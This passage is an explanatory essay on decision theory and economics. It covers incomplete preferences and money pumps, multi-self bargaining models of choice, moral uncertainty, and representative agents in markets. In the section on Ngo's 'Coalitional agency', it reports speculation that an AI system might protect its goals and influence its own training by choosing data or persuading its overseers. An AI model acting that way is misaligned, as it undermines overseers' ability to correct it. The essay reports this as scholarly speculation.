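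This pump is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences, because the pair's preferences permit each trade but do not require it. Under the veto rule, the pair would refuse the trader's first offer. Under Caprice, it may accept anchovy but must then refuse mushroom, because it has already given up pepperoni. The money pump counts against such an agent only if rational choice depends on what can still happen, and not on what the agent turned down earlier.

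In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues that the money-pump argument for completeness depends on an assumption that is probably false. An agent that remembers the options it has rejected can avoid the pump by refusing anything worse than one of them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem follows from its axioms alone, but arguing that capable agents will satisfy those axioms also requires claims about how such agents choose.

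Gustafsson rejects resolute choice, which likewise lets earlier plans affect later decisions. But sticking to a plan requires less sacrifice when preferences are incomplete than when they are cyclic. An agent with cyclic preferences can escape a money pump only by choosing, at some step, an option she likes less than another available option. When the pair refuses mushroom, it chooses between two pizzas that it doesn't rank, so it never acts against a preference.

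Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* reaches a similar conclusion about someone who cannot compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari. Bradley argues that people with such gaps in their preferences can still make rational sequences of choices, but that the link between what a person prefers and what she may rationally choose is subtler than theorists usually assume.

Another dispute is whether the contract is an improvement for a single agent. Suppose one bet gives the agent a mushroom pizza if a coin lands heads and an anchovy pizza if it lands tails, while a second bet on the same coin gives her anchovy on heads and pepperoni on tails. Both bets offer an even chance of anchovy, and they differ only in whether the other possible pizza is mushroom or pepperoni. Yet whichever way the coin lands, she does not rank the two pizzas that the bets would give her.

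Some philosophers conclude that she may choose either bet. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the bet with pepperoni, because it gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers. If she satisfies the independence axiom and prefers pepperoni to mushroom, she must also prefer an even chance of pepperoni or anchovy to an even chance of mushroom or anchovy. The contract moves probability in the same way, so she must count it as an improvement.

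### A rule that never settles for less

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent can keep her preferences incomplete without accepting sure losses or missing sure gains if she follows a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, she considers the plans still open to her and rejects any that she likes less than another, along with any exactly as good as one she has already rejected. This test comes from Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. If only some of the remaining plans were acceptable at an earlier point, she chooses among those.

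If the agent knows which choices lie ahead, this rule never leaves her with an outcome she likes less than another she could have reached. When there are chance events, she still follows only plans that were acceptable at the start. This holds for an agent who replans at every step if the probability of an event does not depend on what she would do after it, and for an agent who reasons backwards from the last decision even if it does. Her preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

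The table shows which pizzas each rule allows the pair to end up with when it knows both offers in advance.

| Rule | Holds mushroom; offers of anchovy, then pepperoni | Holds pepperoni; offers of anchovy, then mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Veto any change that makes either man worse off | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
| Choose freely at each step between unranked pizzas | Any of the three | Any of the three |
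| Caprice or Dynamic Strong Maximality | Anchovy or pepperoni | Anchovy or pepperoni |
| Follow the contract's ranking | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |

If the pair doesn't know that an offer of pepperoni will follow, Petersen's rule allows it to keep mushroom, which it may later regret. Petersen blames this loss on ignorance rather than incompleteness. An agent with complete preferences who thought mushroom and anchovy equally good could make the same mistake.

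### Acting as if the gaps were filled

Wentworth replied that Petersen's agent fills the gaps in her preferences at the start, when she picks one of the acceptable plans. From then on, she behaves as if she had complete preferences that favoured that plan. Wentworth cares about how the agent behaves, so it makes little difference to him that she could have picked another plan.

Petersen answers that we should distinguish between what an agent may choose, must choose and does choose. A hungry and thirsty mule may be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred the hay.

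The difference matters for predicting choices. Suppose the agent picks plain anchovy over pepperoni today. If her preferences were complete, she would like anchovy at least as much as pepperoni, so next week she would choose anchovy with a free drink over pepperoni. But if she has a gap, she may choose pepperoni over anchovy with the drink, and no complete ranking can explain both choices. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) presents a test of whether someone's choices fit an incomplete preference, which works even if we observe only some of the choices that person would make.

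But this reversal depends on the agent making the two decisions separately. Suppose that, like John and David, she has two utility functions, and that each adds up the utilities from both weeks. Anchovy followed by pepperoni is worth (4, 5), and pepperoni followed by anchovy with the drink is worth (4.1, 5.1). If she plans both weeks together, Caprice excludes the reversal because the second plan is better under both functions.

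The separating-line argument generalizes this point. If the agent can randomize between plans and rejects any plan that some other plan or lottery beats under both utility functions, the plan she follows maximizes a weighted sum of the two functions. Wentworth is therefore right about decisions the agent plans together, but Petersen is right that the agent's choices need not fit any single ranking when she plans separately for each new problem. Parties who used Nash's rule also needed a common plan before the same weights applied to all their decisions.

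Petersen also considers agents who discover options they had not imagined. Suppose the pair chooses anchovy over pepperoni, and the shop then unexpectedly offers mushroom in exchange. The pair doesn't rank anchovy against mushroom, but it has turned down pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom. It must refuse the trade to avoid ending up with something worse than the pepperoni it could have had. Here it acts as if it preferred anchovy to mushroom.

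Petersen proves a limit on this effect for decisions without chance events. Suppose the options fall into classes such that the agent ranks any two options in the same class but never ranks options from different classes against each other. The agent then remains free to choose between the best options of the different classes whenever they are available, however many new options appear. With only mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, there are two classes, and the pair always remains free to choose between pepperoni and anchovy.

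The limit does not apply to the full menu. The pair ranks sausage above both anchovy and pepperoni, so sausage would have to be in the same class as each of them, but anchovy and pepperoni are in different classes. Any option that beats two unranked options causes this problem, and such options are common. For example, someone who can't compare a scuba holiday with a safari would probably prefer winning both to either one.

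These rules also give the agent no reason to keep the gaps in her preferences. Thornley accepts that she may not mind filling one, because a new preference between two options she doesn't rank would never make her choose something she now likes less. The loss that Wentworth and Lorell describe need not lead her to complete her preferences, but they may still gradually become more complete.

### Who signs the contract

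John and David both stand to gain from a contract between them, but Petersen points out that a single agent with incomplete preferences is not the same as a group of subagents. Wentworth responds that if an agent's subagents would trade with each other to fill the gaps in her preferences, the agent would commit to acting the same way.

But we can't infer who an agent's subagents are from her preferences. Suppose we add to John and David a third subagent, whose utility is the sum of theirs. He never vetoes anything that the other two both accept, so the committee has the same preferences and gaps as before, but the bargain changes. With one offer and scarce anchovy, Nash's rule for two parties had David give up his veto with a probability of 0.625. With three parties, the product of the gains is largest when that probability is about 0.68. John then gains 0.087 instead of 0.075, and David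 gains 0.032 instead of 0.0375. To predict how a single agent would fill her gaps, we would need to know who her subagents are as well as what she prefers.

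## One person as several bargainers, and the revision of preferences

A committee model predicts a person's choices only if it specifies who the members are and how they reach agreement. *Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) specifies both. In its model, a person has two selves that each rank the options by a single criterion and strike a new bargain over every menu. The resulting choices do not maximize a single utility function, but they reproduce two habits that psychologists and marketing researchers have found in real people.

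### Two selves choose a flat

Suppose Carol is looking for a flat. One of her selves cares only about the commute and the other only about the local schools. Each self gives a flat one point for every available flat that it ranks lower. Each flat then has two scores, and the selves pick the flat whose lower score is highest.

Flat A has better schools, but flat B has a better commute. If these are the only options, each gets one point from one of Carol's selves and none from the other, so she might take either. Adding a third flat, C, breaks the tie.

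| Flat C | Ranking by commute | Ranking by schools | Lower scores of A, B, C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the menu | B, A | A, B | 0, 0, – | A or B |
| Worse than B in both respects | B, C, A | A, B, C | 0, 1, 0 | B |
| Best commute, worst schools | C, B, A | A, B, C | 0, 1, 0 | B |
| Worse than A in both respects | B, A, C | A, C, B | 1, 0, 0 | A |

The second row shows the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A, makes people more likely to choose B. The third row shows the compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes people more likely to choose the middle one. According to de Clippel and Eliaz, people in a typical experiment split about evenly between A and B, but the vast majority choose B once C is added. In a 1989 study by Itamar Simonson, the same group of people showed both effects to roughly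 the same degree.

No fixed utility function allows these choices, because Carol takes B over A in the second and third rows but A over B in the last.

Two self-interested bargainers would reach the same result as the scores, which makes the scores less arbitrary than they may look. Suppose the selves take turns to propose a flat. If the responder refuses, that flat is removed from the menu and the responder makes the next proposal. If only one flat is left, it is chosen. When two flats are left, the responder gets the one it prefers, either by accepting it or by refusing the other. So with only A and B on the menu, Carol's choice depends on which self proposes first.

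Now the selves can also choose C, the flat with the best commute and the worst schools, and the commute self begins. If it proposes C, the schools self refuses, because A and B then remain and the commute self will get B, which the schools self prefers to C. If the commute self proposes B, the schools self accepts, because refusing would leave A and C and lead to C. Proposing A would give the schools self its favourite. The selves therefore end up with B. The same reasoning leads to B if the schools self begins, or if C is a worse version of B. Nejat Anbarci proved in 2006 that the equilibrium of this game always agrees with the scoring rule. Although C is not chosen, its presence changes what each self can expect after a refusal. An unchosen option could not have this effect under Nash's rule with a fixed disagreement point.

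The model does not account for how far apart the options are. If three flats score (100, 1), (50, 50) and (1, 100) on the two criteria, the middle one is an attractive compromise, but the rule would pick it even if its scores were (2, 2). De Clippel and Eliaz acknowledge this and suggest using the distances between options as well as their order.

People may also respond to the menu because they learn from it. In a story by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon rather than steak, but switches to steak when he hears that the restaurant also serves frog's legs. He detests frog's legs, but takes them as a sign that the chef can cook. One utility function explains his behaviour if it takes into account the quality of the steak as well as which dish he orders. Emir Kamenica showed in 2008 that rational but poorly informed consumers can display both of Carol's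 habits in some markets. De Clippel and Eliaz reply that people also display them in experiments with no seller to learn from.

### How much several selves can explain

De Clippel and Eliaz give eight conditions that a person's choices satisfy if and only if two selves could have produced them by this rule. One is that if she always picks x when only x and y are available, she never picks y from a larger menu containing x. Some of the conditions hold however many selves she has. For example, her choices from pairs can't form a cycle, because the rule picks one option alone from a pair only when every self prefers it.

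Most models of this kind rule out far less. In 2002 Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler considered a person who has several rankings and applies one of them to each menu, with no restriction on which one. If there are ten options, ten rankings can explain any pattern of choices, because each option can be at the top of one ranking and she can apply the ranking that has her chosen option at the top. They showed that nine rankings are enough.

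In that model the selves take turns rather than bargain, but a fixed rule for combining their wishes doesn't solve the problem. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that even a researcher who knows how the selves' preferences combine typically can't test the model without limiting the number of selves. An earlier version of the paper (2012) measures how irrational a set of choices is by counting "mistakes". If rescaling the selves' utilities doesn't affect the result, five selves are generally enough to account for each mistake.

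So the claim that a person is a group of bargainers has little content until we know something about the group from another source. In Carol's case we had one, because anyone can look up commuting times and school results.

### Moral theories as bargainers

Someone unsure which moral theory is true also knows who the bargainers are. Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored the idea that she should decide as if a representative of each theory were bargaining in her head. The representatives use a version of Nash's rule that raises each theory's gain to the power of her credence in that theory (how probable she thinks it is) and then multiplies the results.

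Suppose Carol has $100 to give away. She has a credence of 0.9 in a theory on which only reducing human poverty matters, and a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which only helping farm animals matters. On each theory, the value of a donation to its cause is proportional to the amount. The rule first gives each cause what it would get if bargaining failed, then divides the rest in proportion to Carol's credences.

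| What happens if the theories fail to agree | To poverty | To animals |
|---|---|---|
| Carol gives nothing | $90 | $10 |
| Carol wastes half the money and splits the rest evenly | $70 | $30 |
| Carol follows the theory she finds more probable | $100 | $0 |

When John and David fail to agree, they get a default outcome, such as a cheese pizza. There is no default outcome when two moral theories conflict in one person's mind, so Carol has to stipulate a disagreement point. Her choice changes how much she gives to each cause, even though her credences and the theories stay the same.

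On the main rival approach, she chooses the option with the highest average value across the theories, weighted by her credences. This would give her a single utility function, but only if the theories' values have a common unit. It also lets an improbable theory dominate if the stakes are enormous on that theory. If a dollar for animals is worth a thousand times as much on the second theory as a dollar for the poor is on the first, the average is highest when she gives everything to animals. Under Nash's rule, multiplying one side's utilities by a thousand doesn't change the division. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this resistance to extreme theories an advantage of bargaining, but they tentatively conclude that the rival approach is better overall.

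As in other uses of Nash's rule, the weights also vary from one decision to the next unless Carol makes a single plan for all her giving.

### Coalitions and cycles

The committees with vetoes in the last section could leave options unranked, but their preferences couldn't form cycles. A committee that doesn't need everyone's consent can have both unranked options and cycles. In 2019 Kazuhiro Hara, Efe Ok and Gil Riella proposed a representation in which an agent has a collection of coalitions, each of them a set of utility functions. She likes one lottery at least as much as another if every utility function in at least one coalition gives it at least as high an expected utility. If there is only one coalition, the representation reduces to the committee with vetoes when the coalition contains every self, and to an ordinary expected-utility maximizer when it has one member.

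Suppose an agent has three selves, and any two of them form a coalition.

| Option | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Selves 1 and 3 prefer A to B, selves 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and selves 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each self is consistent.

She still satisfies independence. Mixing the same third lottery into two options, with the same probability, shrinks every self's gain or loss from switching between them by the same proportion, so the same coalitions approve the switch. Hara and his co-authors proved the converse. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy independence, and she finds each lottery at least as good as itself, then some collection of coalitions fits those preferences, even if they are incomplete or cyclic.

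The result is so general because the coalitions need not correspond to anything real. With a finite number of prizes, we can form a coalition for each exchange the agent accepts, made up of all the utility functions that favour it. The members of that coalition all favour another exchange only if it moves probability between the prizes in the same proportions, and independence already requires the agent to accept any such exchange. So we can use the theorem to describe an inconsistent agent, but it doesn't show that she contains anyone who could bargain.

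### Three ways to repair a cycle

If the three selves are real, they have a reason to bargain, because a trader can use the cycle as a money pump. Two selves approve of each trade, but all three bear the loss. They would all gain by agreeing to stop trading around the cycle.

The bargainers within one person disagree about which agreement to make. If they settle on a weighted sum of their utilities, small differences in the weights determine the ranking.

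| Weights of selves 1, 2, 3 | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Ranking | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | A, B, C | C over A |
| 2, 3, 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | B, C, A | A over B |
| 2, 2, 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 | C, A, B | B over C |

The same three repairs are open to an agent who isn't divided into selves but notices that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reversing any one of these preferences leaves a consistent ranking, and each reversal puts a different option on top. Reversing two gives her the other three possible rankings. Consistency therefore rules out the cycle but gives her no reason to choose one ranking over another. The threat of a money pump doesn't give her one either, since all six rankings protect her equally well from the trader.

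She could reverse the weakest preference. If she would pay $1 to exchange B for A, $5 to exchange C for B and $2 to exchange A for C, she would give up her preference for A over B and rank B first. This is sensible, but it requires knowing how strong her preferences are, which the cycle doesn't show. The order of her decisions could also determine her ranking. Suppose she decides about two pairs and lets transitivity determine the third. She will rank A first if she starts with A against B and B against C, but B first if she starts with B against C and C against A.

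Even after the repair, she has only a ranking, which doesn't determine how she chooses between lotteries.

### What people do when they see the conflict

An agent who reflects on a conflict between a principle and her choices can also give up the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested what people do when they face such a conflict. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and showed them six rules for choosing between lotteries, including transitivity and independence. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, and the participants didn't know the prizes.

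For each rule, participants said whether they wanted the experimenters to apply it for them or preferred to choose for themselves. Someone who picked transitivity and then chose lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A if the experimenters selected the choice between A and C for payment. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which came from earlier studies in which people had broken the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and their choices. They could change any of the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

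On average, about 85 per cent of participants picked a given rule. To check that people weren't just being agreeable, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A". About 10 per cent picked these opposites. But people who had picked a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict alone |
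|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases people made changes that did not remove the conflict, or changed their choices and dropped the rule as well.

The rule in the first row forbids the habit that Carol's bargaining selves produce, letting an unchosen option decide between two others. Some of the questions used decoys like the inferior flat, and when people saw that they had broken the rule, they usually changed their choices. So even if a bargain between two selves explains why people respond to decoys, many of them would not endorse the result.

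The support for independence is weaker. People left almost half of the conflicts between their choices and this rule unresolved, perhaps because they didn't understand a rule about mixtures of lotteries or didn't accept it. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online study of independence with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 24 per cent. When the rule was the opposite of independence, which was deliberately bad, the figures were 31 and 22 per cent. Participants who did well on a test of careful reasoning dropped independence about as often as they changed their choices to fit it.

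People left some conflicts alone because they were tired. In a version of the laboratory study where choosing for oneself cost $1, people had more conflicts to review. They left 33 per cent of them alone at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65 per cent at the last.

Nielsen and Rehbeck are careful not to conclude that violations are mistakes in general. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have examined whether they are, and that both of the main methods involve some "education" or "preaching". The results do suggest that people who accept transitivity will often restore it once they see that they have broken it. They do not show which preferences such people adopt. A participant with a cycle could change any of the three choices, and the study was not designed to show whether revised choices are more or less cautious.

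### Keeping old goals or simplifying them

Reflection can change what an agent wants as well as how she chooses. The AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses this in *Coalitional agency*, an essay about how an AI system's goals might develop as it becomes more intelligent. He had earlier argued that such a system would keep making its goals more systematic until it pursued one simple goal that humans would find worthless. In this essay he considers why the system itself might resist this process.

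An agent has a reason to protect its goals, because it probably won't achieve a goal it abandons. But it can't protect them completely, because they depend on concepts that it may outgrow. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose main goal is for his soul to reach heaven. If he later concludes that souls and heaven don't exist, he could drop the goal or replace it with a related one, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. If he kept the goal unchanged, he would have to base his actions on increasingly convoluted hypotheticals in which God existed.

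Ngo proposes that the agent settles this tension by bargaining. His account rests on three assumptions, and he raises an objection to each.

- Each goal behaves like a subagent that understands its situation and tries to survive. It is controversial whether AI systems understand their situation, so it is even more speculative to say this of their parts. Ngo finds it plausible for subagents that correspond to broad worldviews, and less so for smaller ones.
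- The agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and the others determines how the others change. But the training process may change an AI system without asking for its consent. Ngo replies that in the long run a system might influence its own training, for example by choosing the data or by persuading the people in charge.
- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, though they affect how strong each goal's position is and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. But without an outside enforcer, it is unclear what could make an agreement binding, and a later version of the agent may find an old promise very costly.

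The last problem is harder for one agent over time than for the two farmers who shared their harvests. Either farmer could punish the other by ending the arrangement, but a past self can't punish a later one. Ngo suggests that the agent might keep its promises because, if it breaks its past self's commitments, it has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. He adds that promises to past selves are usually easy to keep, because the later self is more capable and has more resources. This makes small promises more secure, but it doesn't help with the demanding ones that raised the objection.

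If Ngo is right, the agent's final goals depend heavily on where it started. A crude early goal could keep influence it secured before more sophisticated goals appeared. The agent would reach one simple goal only in the extreme case where the wish to systematize had overwhelming bargaining power. Ngo doesn't expect the coalition to behave as an expected-utility maximizer in the meantime, because he finds Garrabrant's case against independence persuasive.

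Ngo describes his whole account as speculative and vague, and a reader objected that it never explains what a goal is. Ngo also worries that a coalition may work badly if every subagent has a say in every decision, as organizations do when the boundaries between departments break down. He suggests giving subagents separate areas of responsibility or reorganizing them from time to time, though the subagents may not trust a reorganization imposed from above.

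### Selves as probability distributions

Ngo has since worked on a more formal account of how subagents combine. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to a set of outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. They define the agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that probability, because most neural networks are trained to give a high log-probability to the training data.

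Lee and colleagues combine several agents by adding up the agents' utilities with fixed weights and converting the sum back into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each agent's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying them across agents, and rescaling the products to add up to 1. The method is called logarithmic pooling. A simpler method, linear pooling, takes a weighted average of the probabilities.

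Suppose Carol has one self that likes the theatre and another that likes football, but both like dinner with friends best. The two selves have equal weight.

| | Theatre | Football | Dinner | Self 1's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 alone | 9% | 1% | 90% | −0.36 |
| Self 2 alone | 1% | 9% | 90% | |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% | −0.32 |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.45 |

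Self 1 does better in the logarithmic pool than alone, and since the example is symmetrical, so does self 2. The linear pool leaves both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit some members without harming others. They compare it to letting a randomly chosen member decide, which can be very bad for members with opposed tastes.

Logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone only if there are at least three outcomes. Suppose the only outcomes are theatre and football, and self 1 gives theatre a higher probability than self 2 does. The pooled probability for theatre is then lower than self 1's and higher than self 2's. Self 1 gains from this only if its own probability for theatre is below one half, and self 2 gains only if its own is above one half. Since self 1's probability is the higher one, they can't both gain.

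These gains depend on what the pool is compared with. Both selves gain from the pool because it makes dinner more likely, but either could do better alone by choosing dinner every time, for an expected utility of −0.11. An expected-utility maximizer with these utilities would do that and would not need a coalition. The comparison makes more sense for a system that draws its actions at random from its own probabilities, as a language model can when it produces the next word.

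The model also assumes a weighted sum of utilities because this is the standard method in welfare economics, so it can't show that subagents would arrive at one by bargaining. But within the model, Lee and colleagues construct groups of subagents for which no choice of positive weights makes every member better off.

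## What markets, households and laboratory groups show

Markets are the largest groups that economists have tried to describe with a single utility function. Wentworth writes in *Why Not Subagents?* that his interest in subagents began with financial markets, which are very hard to exploit because traders compete away any sure profit. The usual arguments for expected utility suggest that anything so hard to exploit maximizes a utility function, and he wanted to know what a market's utility function was.

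### The weights in a market

In a competitive equilibrium, people take prices as given and buy what they like best within their budgets, and supply equals demand. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Negishi (1960) proved that this equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, given the goods available. Each person's weight is the reciprocal of the extra utility that one more dollar would give them. If another dollar would add 0.1 to Alice's utility and 0.2 to Bob's, their weights are 10 and 5. The dollar then adds 1 to the weighted sum whoever gets it, so no small transfer between them can raise the sum.

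Negishi's proof starts by giving each person's utility an arbitrary weight. Maximizing the weighted sum gives each person a bundle of goods, and gives each good a price equal to what one more unit would add to the sum. The proof then lowers the weight of anyone whose bundle costs more than their possessions are worth at those prices, and raises the weight of anyone whose bundle costs less. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights needs no adjustment, and with those weights everyone can exactly afford their bundle.

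The weights therefore depend on what people own. Suppose Alice has ten loaves of bread and Bob has ten bottles of wine. Alice's utility is ¾ of the logarithm of her bread plus ¼ of the logarithm of her wine, and Bob's has the two fractions reversed. Alice always spends three quarters of her income on bread, and Bob spends a quarter of his. With these utilities, the marginal utility of a dollar is the reciprocal of a person's income, so the weights are proportional to income. The table shows what happens if a court awards Alice two of Bob's bottles before they trade.

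| | Bob owns all the wine | Alice owns two of the bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a loaf, in bottles | 1 | 1.4 |
| Incomes of Alice and Bob, in bottles | 10 and 10 | 16 and 8 |
| Alice consumes | 7.5 loaves, 2.5 bottles | 8.6 loaves, 4 bottles |
| Bob consumes | 2.5 loaves, 7.5 bottles | 1.4 loaves, 6 bottles |
| Weights | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The award doubles Alice's relative weight, although only two of the twenty items change hands. She spends most of her new income on bread, which raises the value of the loaves she already owned. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* says such weights follow a "one dollar one vote" principle. They are larger for the richer party, whereas the weights behind Nash's rule are smaller for the party that gains more.

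Both outcomes in the table are Pareto-optimal and maximize a weighted sum, so premises 1 and 2 hold, but premise 3 fails because the weights change. An observer who saw only total quantities and prices could describe the first market as one person who spends half her income on bread. To match the market after the award, that imaginary person would have to spend seven twelfths of her income on bread.

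### When the distribution of wealth doesn't matter

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when a market has a representative agent whose tastes do not depend on who owns what. As Jackson and Yariv (2018) explain in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, everyone's Engel curves must be straight lines with the same slope. An Engel curve shows how a person's purchases of a good change with income at fixed prices. If the slopes are the same, moving a dollar from one person to another lowers one person's purchases by exactly as much as it raises the other's. Alice and Bob fail this test because she spends 75 cents of an extra dollar on bread and he spends 25.

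Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, states the condition as a formula. The highest utility person i can reach with wealth wᵢ at prices p must have the form aᵢ(p) + b(p)wᵢ, where aᵢ can differ from person to person but b must be the same for everyone. Adding up these expressions gives the representative agent's utility, which at given prices depends only on total wealth.

The condition holds for a group whose members have identical tastes and spend their income in the same proportions whether rich or poor. It also holds if each member spends every extra dollar on the same good, such as cash savings, and values that good in proportion to its amount. In this second case, business partners could settle questions of fairness with side payments without changing their joint choices. Outside such cases the condition is unrealistic, and surveys of family spending regularly find curved Engel curves.

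A weaker kind of representative agent exists if the distribution of income never changes. Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, describe a case in which each person's share is the same for every good, so someone who owns 60 per cent of the bread also owns 60 per cent of the wine. Price changes then can't make one person richer relative to another. If each person also divides their spending in the same proportions at every income, the market acts like one consumer with fixed weights equal to the members' shares of total wealth. Premise 3 holds in this market as long as those shares stay the same.

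Jackson and Yariv go further than Gorman by requiring the representative agent to have the same type of utility function as the people she represents. They prove that when people consume separately, this requires everyone's utility to be linear in consumption. Even when people share everything, the requirement usually isn't met. Suppose two people share a reward, and each has a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion (a measure of caution about gambles proportional to one's wealth). If the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8 and the pair adds up the two utilities, the pair's coefficient is 0.5 when the reward is 1 but about 0.24 when it is 100. This is a problem for economists who estimate one person's caution from a group's behaviour. The sum is still a single utility function, though of a different type from either member's, so the result isn't evidence against convergence.

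### Almost any market demand is possible

Without restrictions like Gorman's, economic theory implies very little about how a market as a whole will behave. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved this in the early 1970s. Their theorem concerns excess demand, the amount people want to hold at given prices minus the amount they own. A market's total excess demand changes continuously with prices, always has a total value of zero because people spend exactly what they have, and stays the same if all prices double. Debreu showed that any function with these three properties could be the excess demand of some group of ordinary consumers, with no more consumers than goods, as long as no price is too close to zero.

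The buyers in a market may together choose the total bundle x when they could have afforded y, and later choose y when they could have afforded x. No utility maximizer would make both choices. The market may also have several equilibria.

Toda and Walsh give an example of a market with two people and two goods that clears at three different prices. Each person starts with one unit of each good. Each person's utility from a good is quadratic, rising more and more slowly until the person has two units and wants no more. The first person puts a tenth of the weight on good 1 and the rest on good 2, and the second person does the reverse.

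| Price of good 2 relative to good 1 | Weights of persons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 3.25 | 1 to 4.9 |

The two people have the same tastes and possessions in every row, so an observer who knew all of these still couldn't work out the weights. Toda and Walsh consider quadratic utility arguably pathological, because people with such utility become less willing to accept a given gamble as they get richer. With logarithmic utilities, the same market has only one equilibrium.

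### Kirman's critique

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, concluded from results like these that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". Economists often use such an agent to predict the effects of a new policy. But most policies affect people differently, so an agent that matched the group's choices before the change may not match them afterwards. In the bread and wine market, an economist who had fitted a utility function before the court's decision would have predicted no change in the price of bread.

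He also discusses an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative agent prefers situation a to situation b, although everyone she represents prefers b. The members did not choose a over b, because anyone who prefers their bundle in b must have been unable to afford it in a. The agent's preference for a comes from fitting one utility function to all the group's choices. A function can therefore predict a group's purchases perfectly and still be useless for judging what would be good for its members. The example also shows that a group can behave as if it had a single utility function without that function being a sum of the members' utilities with positive weights, although the convergence argument joins the two ideas. Any such sum would rank b above a, since every member prefers b.

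A market may not behave like one person even if its members are very similar. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that total demand can take any of the forms that Debreu's theorem allows, even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. Differences between people may do more than similarity to make a market behave like one person, because if each person's demand is odd at a different price, the oddities can cancel out in the total.

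Crockett, Friedman and Oprea (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Preferences and General Equilibrium*, tested this with real people's attitudes to risk. In each of four sessions, 28 participants received tokens that paid out only if a coin landed heads, or only if it landed tails. They chose how many to exchange at each of 25 prices. The researchers then calculated how markets of these people would behave. About half of the simplest markets, which combined copies of one pair of participants, had either no equilibrium or more than one. But all sixteen markets they built from twelve different people had exactly one equilibrium.

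The participants then traded in these markets, where prices rose or fell until supply matched demand. Prices usually settled at the levels predicted from their earlier choices. The exceptions were all in markets that the researchers had already classified as fragile because small changes in people's preferences would have moved the equilibrium.

This is encouraging for predicting prices, but it tests only a precondition of premise 3. A single equilibrium does not imply a single utility function, as the bread and wine market shows. To test whether the weights stay the same, the researchers would have had to move tokens between participants and compare the results.

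### Why nobody gets rich from the missing contracts

Wentworth and Lorell argue that members of a group without a representative agent can always sign a contract that benefits all of them. A third party could arrange the contract and keep part of the gains. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask why economists who deny that markets have a representative agent haven't become rich by arranging such contracts.

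The two farmers with unreliable harvests show how large the reward could be. A farmer who eats only her own harvest has an average utility of 0.5, the same as she would get from a steady quarter of a unit of food. A broker who collected every harvest and gave each farmer slightly more than a quarter of a unit could keep almost half of all the food, which is roughly how insurance companies make money.

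But the broker has to know what each farmer is willing to pay, and has to collect the harvest from a farmer who would rather keep it. Many contracts are missing because solving these problems would cost more than the contract would yield. The group then has no single utility function, and nobody can profit from the lack of one.

The challenge is also wrong to assume that a group without a representative agent must be wasting something. In the bread and wine market, no further contract could benefit both Alice and Bob, whether or not the court awards her the bottles, yet no fixed set of weights fits both outcomes. When economists deny that a representative agent exists, they often mean only that a market fails Gorman's condition, and an efficient market can fail it.

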